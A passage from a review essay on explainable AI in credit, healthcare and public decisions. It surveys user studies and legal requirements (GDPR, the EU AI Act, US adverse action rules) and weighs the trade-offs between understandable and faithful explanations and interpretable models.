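Researchers often don't distinguish between these outcomes. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 user studies and found that researchers frequently use terms like "transparency" and "understandability" interchangeably. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies and found that most work in the field measures understanding, trust and performance. But "understanding" can mean that people passed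 a test or only that they said they understood.

An explanation can improve one outcome and worsen another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing how a model worked also made participants worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

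### What affected people think of the reasons they get

The largest experiment on public decisions had 4,250 participants, whom Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, recruited to match the German population in age, gender and education. They read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another city, a mother applying for a daycare place and a student applying for a master's programme. Either an official or an automated system made the decision, and participants saw one of five kinds of reason:

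- no reason
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria
- the criteria and how they led to this result
- the criteria and what would have changed the result

Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones overall. Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings more than general criteria did, especially for automated decisions, which participants then sometimes rated as fair as human ones.

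Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves rather than taking them from a real system, so participants could not tell whether a reason was true. The experiment is good evidence that people value specific reasons, but it does not show that they can recognise faithful ones.

People don't always prefer human decisions, either. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl gave 200 people the same thorough explanations for human and automated decisions, and the participants rated the automated decisions as fairer.

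In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel more fairly informed. The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. An applicant may therefore appreciate an explanation but still think the procedure is unfair if she cannot challenge the result.

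It is harder to say which kind of explanation people find fairest. In three experiments on decisions such as loans and insurance quotes, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*) found that the style of explanation affected how just people thought the decisions were mainly when the same person saw several styles. A rejected applicant normally sees only one explanation, so experiments that ask people to compare several may exaggerate how much style matters to applicants.

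Some newer loan studies make such comparisons. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people which of two messages would be more useful to a rejected customer. Both said the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318, but one added "because your Age is 57". People preferred messages that included such a reason. In this example, the reason could also be evidence of age discrimination. In the pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants chose between two sets of changes that would each have led to approval. Their choices can show which advice people prefer, but not whether they could follow it.

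### Readers whom the studies leave out

People with disabilities are almost absent from this research. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Three mentioned accessibility, mainly the use of colours that colour-blind people can distinguish. Only one included participants who reported a visual impairment, and none included people with other disabilities.

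This is a serious gap because researchers usually present explanations as pictures. The most common methods in the review were SHAP, used in 33 studies, and LIME, used in 30. Both typically produce charts, which a blind applicant's screen reader cannot read aloud unless someone has also written out their content.

Peixoto and colleagues developed a prototype with experts from a Canadian organisation for blind people and tried it with people with sight loss. Participants understood simplified explanations better than detailed ones, and needed the information in more than one form. These findings are preliminary, and because the prototype was for traffic management, the explanations did not concern decisions that affected participants.

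There is even less evidence on people with limited literacy. Henning and Langenbach matched their sample to the population by education, but they recruited online and excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks. People who struggle to read an official letter are unlikely to complete a study like this.

### Do real adverse action notices work?

For about fifty years, US lenders have had to give applicants reasons, but no trial seems to have compared what applicants do after receiving better or worse notices. The available evidence is indirect.

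*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) finds that standard methods for explaining credit models can select, as reasons, features that applicants cannot change or features that would not lead to approval even if applicants changed them. It examines the content of the reasons, so it does not show how many applicants waste effort on them.

A field experiment suggests that information about credit can change behaviour. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman studied more than 400,000 people with student loans. Some received regular messages saying they could view their credit score, and this group later had fewer overdue accounts and slightly higher scores than people who got no messages. But the participants were existing borrowers who could see a score, while a rejected applicant is given reasons for a refusal. The experiment also did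 not test whether anyone found a mistake or got a refusal reversed.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Experiments on professionals more often include wrong results, so they can test whether explanations help people reject them. In the best-known medical study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

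Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also received image-based explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
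| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if the true benefit were at the top of that range, explanations would not have undone all the harm from the biased model.

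According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have used this to dismiss the models' predictions, but they generally did not.

Other early studies had similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Experiments therefore need to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the AI advice in it was always correct, so anyone who simply followed it would also have improved.

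### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer results are more encouraging for some formats. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

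Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their figures support this only in part. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong:

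| Format | Radiologists who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who saw the list, but as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Some of the overall gain may have come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the plain diagnosis remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference. It disappeared when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though that left fewer cases in which AI could make a difference.

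Heatmaps have done less well. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through these stages in order, so part of any gain may have come from looking at the scans again.

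In another of the eight studies, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not clinicians, so the result provides little evidence about diagnosis.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation. Participants decided whether to accept loan applications, and most groups had AI advice. Participants given feature attributions were no more accurate than those in other conditions. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. A bank that asked its staff which explanations were clearest might therefore choose a kind that does less to improve their accuracy.

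### What legal experts found missing

Legal experts have also assessed common explanation methods against the GDPR. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), researchers contacted about thirty academics and practitioners who specialise in AI and law. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The participants imagined advising a bank whose model had refused a customer's loan application.

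All of them saw a chart of which inputs mattered to the model in general, made with SHAP. They also saw two of three explanations of the customer's own result:

- a SHAP chart of how each input affected it
- a table of changed applications that the model would have accepted, made with a method called DiCE
- a rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval, made with a method called LORE

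The experts generally found these explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One described the SHAP chart as "too difficult for me". They missed several things:

- facts about the customer's own case, in the general chart
- the weight of each input and the values at which the result would change
- the effect of changes other than those the method suggested
- plain text to accompany the charts and tables
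- a justification, meaning why the bank was entitled to decide this way

A SHAP chart might show that the customer's age lowered her chances, but to contest the refusal she needs to know whether the bank was allowed to use her age and why it did. She could not learn either from more model data. One interviewee remarked that most of the explanations lacked the kinds of argument a customer would want to make.

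No method met all the experts' demands. A small majority thought the counterfactual table was suitable for contesting the decision, but the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. They were evenly split on whether the customer's SHAP chart would help her contest the refusal. One expert pointed out that customers might learn where to ask further questions, and so could contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

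The experts assessed one customer whom the model had correctly classified as high-risk and another whom it had classified wrongly. They wanted almost the same information in both cases, which makes sense because a customer cannot know in advance whether the model has made a mistake.

Nine experts are too few to represent the legal profession, and State and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They designed the study before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, in which the Court of Justice suggested that counterfactual information might be enough. The experts' doubts do not contradict the Court, because it ruled on what a controller must disclose, while many of their criticisms concern what a customer would need to win a case.

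### Does a clear but unfaithful explanation earn more trust?

People often fail to notice that an explanation is wrong or leaves out something important. This finding partly supports critics of simple explanations, who worry that people will trust a clear but false account more than a complicated true one. However, the evidence does not show that people generally prefer the simpler account.

The most direct evidence for the worry comes from *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), by Lakkaraju and Bastani. They built a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions, then showed explanations of the model to people familiar with such decisions. Participants were far more likely to trust the model if the explanation left out race and gender and named related features instead. These misleading explanations still matched the model's decisions closely, so checking whether they agreed with the model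 would not have exposed them.

Spitzer and colleagues also found that the quality of an explanation had little influence. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was not. "Correct" here means medically correct, which the radiologists could check. They could not check whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it had produced GPT-4's answer.

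Clarity does not always increase trust. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, seeing a simple model with its workings did not make people follow its predictions more closely. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all the formats as about equally helpful, although the formats had very different effects on accuracy. The format that misled them most, a list of five diagnoses, averaged 209 words, slightly more than the step-by-step reasoning.

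In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the explanations showed that the biased model was relying on the wrong information, but clinicians still followed it too often. So a developer cannot assume that a more faithful explanation will make people more cautious. Readers also need to know how to recognize warning signs, and have the time and confidence to act on them.

None of these studies varied clarity and faithfulness separately. To test the worry properly, researchers would have to give people four versions of an explanation (clear and faithful, clear and unfaithful, complicated and faithful, complicated and unfaithful) and include some wrong decisions among those the AI explains.

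### From the laboratory to a real dispute

Experiments can underestimate how well an affected person could use an explanation to spot a mistake. A participant who reads about a stranger's loan application cannot know that the debts listed in it belong to someone else, but the real applicant would recognise the mistake at once. Similarly, clinicians in an experiment cannot examine the patient or order another test.

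Experiments can also make explanations look more useful than they are. Participants have agreed to read the material and usually face no deadline, legal costs or opponent. Someone contesting a real refusal has to find the right office, gather evidence and persuade another person. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that if an employee made the final decision, the person contesting it may also need to know how that employee used the model's result.

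Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had experience of renting out their homes. The participants imagined that an algorithm planned by the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday rentals, and said what help they would need. They wanted information that helped them understand the result and act on it. They also wanted to know who was responsible, and they wanted contact that a written explanation does not provide, namely discussion with officials and support from the city and from other people in the same position.

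Evidence from actual disputes is scarce. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. In the 120 cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs, its outputs or patterns across many cases, succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those without such evidence succeeded in one of 11 (9%).

The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Among people with evidence, 94% succeeded if they had received a detailed explanation and 94% if they had received none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

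Stewart illustrates the point with a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled for $365,000 in 2023. Because the agency could compare results across applicants, it could show that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had used software to filter out older ones.

These figures do not prove that evidence wins cases or that explanations are useless. Strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed, and lawyers may turn down people without evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. He also coded all the cases himself. In borderline cases he counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so he may have counted some as having access because their claims were well prepared. The paper reports only 11 finished cases without access in one table and 13 in another.

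The comparison is also a poor test of explanations. Nearly everyone with evidence won, so a better explanation could hardly have raised their success rate. And the sample includes only people who brought a challenge, while an explanation may help most before that point, when someone reads that a lender refused her because of debts she has never had and decides to complain. If the lender corrects the record the next day, the case never goes to court and doesn't appear in Stewart's data.

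## Where do the legal demands for understandable and faithful explanations conflict?

Most of these laws let a company omit information from an explanation to keep it readable, but they do not let it give a false reason. Conflicts arise when the omissions mislead the reader, when the true reason makes no sense to her, or when the company is allowed to withhold the information she would need to check the explanation. A company can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing a different model or explanation method, but others remain even if the model is simple enough to fit on one page.

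### A few reasons for hundreds of inputs

US credit law requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for an adverse decision, and the official commentary advises against giving more than four. The GDPR requires "concise" information, while the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Article 13 of the AI Act makes both demands by requiring instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but it does not indicate which quality takes priority when they conflict.

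Suppose a model with 300 inputs scores an applicant 60 points below the average. The four inputs with the largest negative effects lowered her score by 7, 5, 4 and 2 points. A notice that names them is correct, but it accounts for only 18 of the 60 points. If six other inputs also lowered her score by 2 points each, the fourth reason is listed instead of one of those only because the lender had to end the list somewhere. US law accepts such a notice because it requires the lender to disclose only the principal reasons, but it doesn't define a cutoff for which reasons count as principal.

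A list of separate inputs also hides how they work together. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure what such a list loses. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to the inputs and check how well the totals predict the model's output for new cases:

share lost = 1 − R²

R² is 1 if the totals match the output perfectly. For one common method, if the inputs are unrelated, the share lost (1 − R²) is exactly the part of the model's behaviour that no list of separate effects could capture. A lender's inputs, such as income and account balance, are related, so for a lender this share is only a rough guide.

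Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether common quality measures detected the damage. The damaged versions scored better than the originals on two measures that reward simple explanations. A company that picks the shortest explanation may therefore pick a worse one.

Developers can remove much of this conflict through their choice of model. A model can be large as a whole and still give each person a short explanation, as Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). For example, a decision tree may have 500 end points but reach each applicant's result through no more than nine questions. The questions and her answers fully explain her result, although an auditor would still have to read the whole tree. If hundreds of inputs interact in every decision, no explanation can be both short and complete.

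### True reasons that make no sense

A US lender must disclose a true reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it puzzles her. Regulation B also requires written notices to be "clear and conspicuous", but this concerns how the lender presents the reason. It does not allow the lender to replace a puzzling reason with a sensible one.

The GDPR also requires the information to be intelligible and useful. "Age of car" may not explain enough to a European applicant, but the bank cannot replace it with a reason the model did not use.

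The model learned only that owners of old cars had missed more payments. The bank might add a plausible cause, such as expensive repairs that leave less money for loan payments, but the model did not learn this. The bank could instead write: "Among our past borrowers, people with older cars missed payments more often. We do not know why." A layperson can understand this explanation, and it does not invent a cause.

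The bank can give an explanation that is both understandable and faithful if "intelligible" means only that the applicant can follow it, but it may not be able to if she is also entitled to a reason that makes sense. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that legal explanations presuppose a cause and a justification, which most machine learning models cannot provide. The bank itself would then have to justify using the car's age, or stop using it.

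A lender can avoid some puzzling reasons for its decisions by constraining the model when it builds it. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but marks down those with five or more. *Monotonicity constraints* prevent this by forcing the score to move in only one direction as an input rises.

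Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested monotonicity constraints, which let a factor move predicted risk in only one direction, on five sets of credit data. The constraints lowered AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, by between almost nothing and about 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on large data sets. A large lender therefore has little reason to accept effects that run in a direction it cannot defend. However, the constraints would not make a factor such as the age of a car a less odd reason for a lending decision.

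### Which counterfactual should the applicant get?

The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation, although it leaves out most of the procedure "actually applied". The Court did not settle whether a true counterfactual is sufficient when it hides an important part of that procedure. US law is clearer, because a counterfactual cannot replace the principal reasons for the decision.

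The difference matters most when a decision depended on something the applicant cannot change. Barocas and colleagues point out that counterfactual methods look for the easiest change. They may therefore conceal that a decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race, and lead the applicant to believe that the result was within her control.

There are also usually several counterfactuals, and the company picks one. Most methods choose the "nearest", which requires a common scale for inputs as different as income and years in a job. A typical formula divides each change by how much that input usually varies among the people in the data:

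distance = sum over all inputs of (size of change ÷ typical variation)

Suppose an applicant would pass if she earned $8,000 more or stayed in her job another year. At one lender, $5,000 of income counts as much as a year in the job. At another lender, which has different customers, a year in the job counts as much as $10,000 of income.

| Change | Distance if $5,000 equals one year | Distance if $10,000 equals one year |
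|---|---|---|
| Earn $8,000 more | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Stay one more year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Advice she receives | Stay in your job | Earn more |

Both lenders give true advice, but neither scale reflects which change is easier for her. If she earns more by changing jobs, her time in the job falls to zero and she may be rejected again. If she waits for a raise, her income and her time in the job both increase, so she may need a raise of less than $8,000.

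Barocas and colleagues warn that the lender could also use this choice to its own advantage, by telling the applicant what to change to qualify for a profitable high-interest loan, but not for a cheaper one. They want companies to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested that a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the nearest one. But each added counterfactual makes the explanation less concise, and there may be no natural place to stop. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that "necessary" reasons are concise but may not exist, while "sufficient" reasons always exist but can be numerous.

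No choice of model removes this problem as long as an applicant can pass in more than one way. Even a simple points table allows many passing combinations, but if the lender gives the applicant the table, she can choose the one that suits her.

### Explaining the model or the decision

When an employee overrules a model's score, even a faithful explanation of the model misdescribes the decision. US credit law prioritizes explaining the decision over explaining the model, because the reasons given must come from the stage of the assessment that the applicant failed. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of both the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

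The GDPR largely avoids this conflict because its right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The conflict returns in a different form under the *SCHUFA* judgment, because a credit bureau may have to explain a score while the phone company that relies on it sets the cut-off. The bureau may explain the score perfectly without knowing how far the customer was from getting a contract.

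People can also misunderstand what a score includes. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

The opposite mistake can happen in hiring. Suppose the software deducts 16 points for a gap in a candidate's CV, and the recruiter, unaware of this, also marks the candidate down for it. An explanation of the score and the recruiter's notes would both accurately mention the gap, but neither would show the candidate that it had counted twice.

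This conflict comes from the procedure, so the employer can reduce it by showing recruiters which facts the score includes and having them record their own reasons when they decide. A more accurate explanation of the model would not help by itself.

### What can the company keep secret?

The applicant knows the facts of her life best, but she learns less about the model than an auditor or regulator does. US law lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. Under the GDPR, an authority or court weighs trade secrets against the person's rights in each case, so neither automatically takes priority. The AI Act gives authorities the technical documentation, but under Article 86 the affected person has a right only to an explanation.

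Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes a reading of the GDPR as layered transparency, where individuals receive meaningful information and regulators and outside experts get deeper access. This protects secrets, but it works only if someone with deeper access looks at the right case. A regulator who inspects the model will not notice that one applicant's debts belong to somebody else. The applicant would notice, but only if the lender told her that the debts affected the decision.

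Companies also argue that people would game a model they understood. Rudin replies that a model people can game is probably badly designed, because raising a credit score should require becoming a better borrower. This argument is convincing for inputs such as unpaid debts, but less so for an input like the time of day someone applies, which anyone can change without becoming more likely to repay.

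Giving the affected person a faithful explanation fails for fraud detection. A fraud model in Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar's *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) relies mainly on how many accounts share an internet address or a device. If the company told a blocked fraudster this, he would use a new device and continue the fraud. Some secrecy is therefore unavoidable in fraud detection, whereas secrecy in lending often protects a business model.

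A simple model can be as opaque as a complex one to the person it scores if the company keeps it secret. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. But a company that charges for each prediction has more to lose by revealing a simple model than a complex one.

### Would interpretable models remove the conflict?

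Rudin's main argument is that companies should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining complex ones. An interpretable model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation of a model too complex to follow must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the company could use the explanation and discard the model.

This is a strong argument against using a simple stand-in to explain a whole model, but it does not apply to every statement about one case. For example, "With a balance of $14,000 you would have passed" can be exactly true of a model nobody understands, though it reveals little about the model.

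Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules use only age, sex and past offences, and one predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. Anyone can read that rule and object to it, which would be much harder with a secret score.

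Recent evidence on credit is less favourable. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (adds up weighted inputs) | 0.715 |
| CatBoost (combines many decision trees) | 0.750 |
| TabPFN-3 (large model trained in advance on other tables) | 0.764 |

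Given 100 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, logistic regression would rank about 71 correctly and TabPFN-3 about 76. TabPFN-3 did better on all 14 data sets. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that a well-known 2015 comparison had already found gains of 3 to 5 points for methods that combine many models. But logistic regression's average predicted default rate was almost exactly right, while TabPFN-3's was 1.4 percentage points too low.

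Better interpretable models than logistic regression are also available. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) uses post-hoc explanations of a complex model to choose inputs for an interpretable one, and reports cutting the number of inputs by more than 80% without losing accuracy. Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models can therefore work together. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, no method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. A lender should therefore try several before concluding that it needs a complex model.

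Evidence from medicine is thinner. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 tasks from biopharmaceutical research, in which interpretable models were only somewhat less accurate. Those tasks are very different from diagnosing patients. Models that read scans are even harder to make interpretable, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin believes developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but this would not reduce a scan to a short list of rules.

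Rudin proposed that companies should not use a complex model for certain important decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The credit results support the weaker version, since they suggest that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies between data sets, and nobody outside the company can currently see how much is lost.

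### Readable to whom?

A model that is open to inspection can still be unreadable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that additive models, which give each input or pair of inputs its own curve or surface, often learn shapes too irregular for a practitioner to interpret. Koike restricted the models to simple shapes and got accuracy close to the irregular versions' on six data sets.

Lumadjeng and colleagues started with a loan formula that multiplies 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. The formula is fully visible, but no applicant could use it. They simplified it step by step and measured how well each version found defaulters (1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.10) and how closely its ranking of borrowers matched the full formula's (1 is identical, and 0 is no relation).

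| Version | Finds defaulters | Same order as full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula, 42 inputs | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Formula with about seven inputs | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Rule that keeps only the direction of each input | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard with whole points | 0.329 | 0.206 |

Dropping most of the inputs barely reduced performance, but the result was still a formula with exponents. The versions written in ordinary words were much worse at finding defaulters. The researchers simplified mechanically, for example by splitting every input at its median, so a more carefully built scorecard would probably do better.

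A lender with such a formula can keep it and use a readable rule to explain it, but the explanation will often be unfaithful. If the lender instead makes decisions with the rule itself, the explanation is faithful by definition, but the decisions may be worse.

They may also be less fair. In the fraud model, the user's sex had almost no weight in the formula. The simplest version flags a user only if four conditions all hold, and one of them is being of a particular sex. The company could explain this rule to anyone, but the rule would never flag a user of the other sex.

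Interpretable models can also give puzzling reasons. The readable version of the loan formula counts a high income as a sign of default. An applicant would understand the words but probably think the lender had made a mistake.

Whether applicants could use such rules remains untested. Lumadjeng and colleagues surveyed 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, who found the simplified rules easier than the formula but disagreed about which rule was best. Finance professionals most often chose the rule in words, while AI researchers preferred points and checklists. A model that is clear to one specialist may therefore not suit another.

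### How each law ranks the two demands

A court would probably reject a false explanation even if the law does not explicitly require faithfulness, because a false account hardly explains anything. The lack of an explicit requirement matters more when an explanation is true but leaves out enough to mislead.

| Rule | On understanding | On faithfulness | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | "Concise", "intelligible", plain language | Procedure and principles "actually applied", according to the Court of Justice | Neither, though technical detail may give way to clarity |
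| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | "Clear and comprehensible" | Silent | Silent |
| AI Act, Article 13 (for deployers) | "Concise" and "clear" | "Complete" and "correct" | Silent |
| AI Act, Article 86 (for affected people) | "Clear and meaningful" | Silent, but must cover the main elements of the decision | Silent |
| US credit law | "Clear and conspicuous" | Specific reasons that accurately describe the factors actually used | Faithfulness, even if the reason is puzzling |
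| FDA guidance and principles (not binding) | Explain the logic when "available and easily understood" | Silent on whether an explanation must match the model | Understanding |

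## Can one system of explanations serve every audience?

No single explanation suits every reader, but a company can draw different explanations from one record of the decision. Researchers disagree about what those explanations should contain, and some would rather put the effort into audits. A lender, for example, could combine most of their proposals.

### Layered explanation

A company that uses layered explanation records how it reached a decision, then writes a separate account for each reader from that record. Tsakalakis and colleagues call their version explainability by design. It has three stages:

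1. A *legal engineer*, who works between the compliance staff and the technical staff, turns legal duties into specific requirements. For a loan, one requirement might be to tell the applicant where the bank got each figure it used.
2. Data engineers link each requirement to entries in an audit trail and build an "explanation assistant", software that turns those entries into sentences.
3. The people who will use the explanations check whether they are suitable.

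This approach lets a bank give each reader enough detail to have grounds for confidence, but no more than the reader can follow. Drawing every account from the same record also makes it harder for the bank to give the applicant one reason and the regulator another.

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute, recommends something similar. It lists six types of explanation: the reasons for the result, who is responsible, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the decision's impact. It advises companies to give people the most relevant types first, then offer the others. Parliament has since changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so the guidance is now more useful for its method than for its account of the law.

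The company writes the record and decides what to take from it, so even a well-organised system could produce neat but useless letters. Tsakalakis and colleagues treat the software's sentences only as drafts, which the responsible staff may have to correct and complete. They also want people to be able to contest the explanation as well as the decision. They tested their scheme only in small pilots, which can show that it is feasible but not that it helps applicants.

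A company also has to plan for explanations early. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in courts, warns that an outside developer's trade secrets could block an explanation later. It therefore argues that courts should take technical and organisational measures while the system is being developed.

### Do legal and technical research meet?

The legal engineer has little research to draw on. A 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that academic attempts to connect law with explainable AI mostly fail, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

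Freiesleben and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on contesting decisions. Legal and ethical scholars often argue that explanation methods help people contest decisions but are vague about how, and very few technical papers examine the question in detail.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* translates provisions of the AI Act into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and marks each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. It then ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match those requirements. A bank could use such a ranking to choose a method, but it would still have to test the method on its own model.

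### Counterfactuals: advice people can act on

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that companies give counterfactual explanations on request, for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions. They would do so even if a person took part in the decision or its effects were minor. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change. A company could provide them without revealing how its model works, so it would have little reason to refuse because the model was complex or secret.

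The weak point is the claim about contesting. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish it from *recourse*, in which a person accepts the decision as correct and changes her circumstances to get a better one. Someone who contests a refusal believes the lender was wrong about her. The paper separates three decisions that can differ:

- **Correct in fact:** approve if she would repay.
- **Correct on her data:** approve if P(she repays, given her true data) > τ
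- **Actual:** approve if the model's estimate of P, from the recorded data, > τ

Here P is a probability and τ is the lender's chosen threshold. A counterfactual describes only the actual decision. If the lender understated the applicant's income by $8,000, "earn $8,000 more" may correctly describe what would change the model's decision, but she already earns that much.

Many applicants, however, don't dispute the decision and only want to know how to get a loan. A counterfactual may be enough for them if they can make the change it describes. It can also help an applicant notice a mistake if the lender includes the figures it used. For example, if the lender writes "your recorded income is $42,000" beside its advice, the applicant can check whether that figure is correct.

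### Justification: why the decision was right

Correctly telling an applicant what lowered their score does not explain why the lender was entitled to refuse the loan. Selbst and Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people who see a model's rules tend to judge them by intuition, which is little help when a pattern is real but strange. They wanted companies to document why they built their models the way they did.

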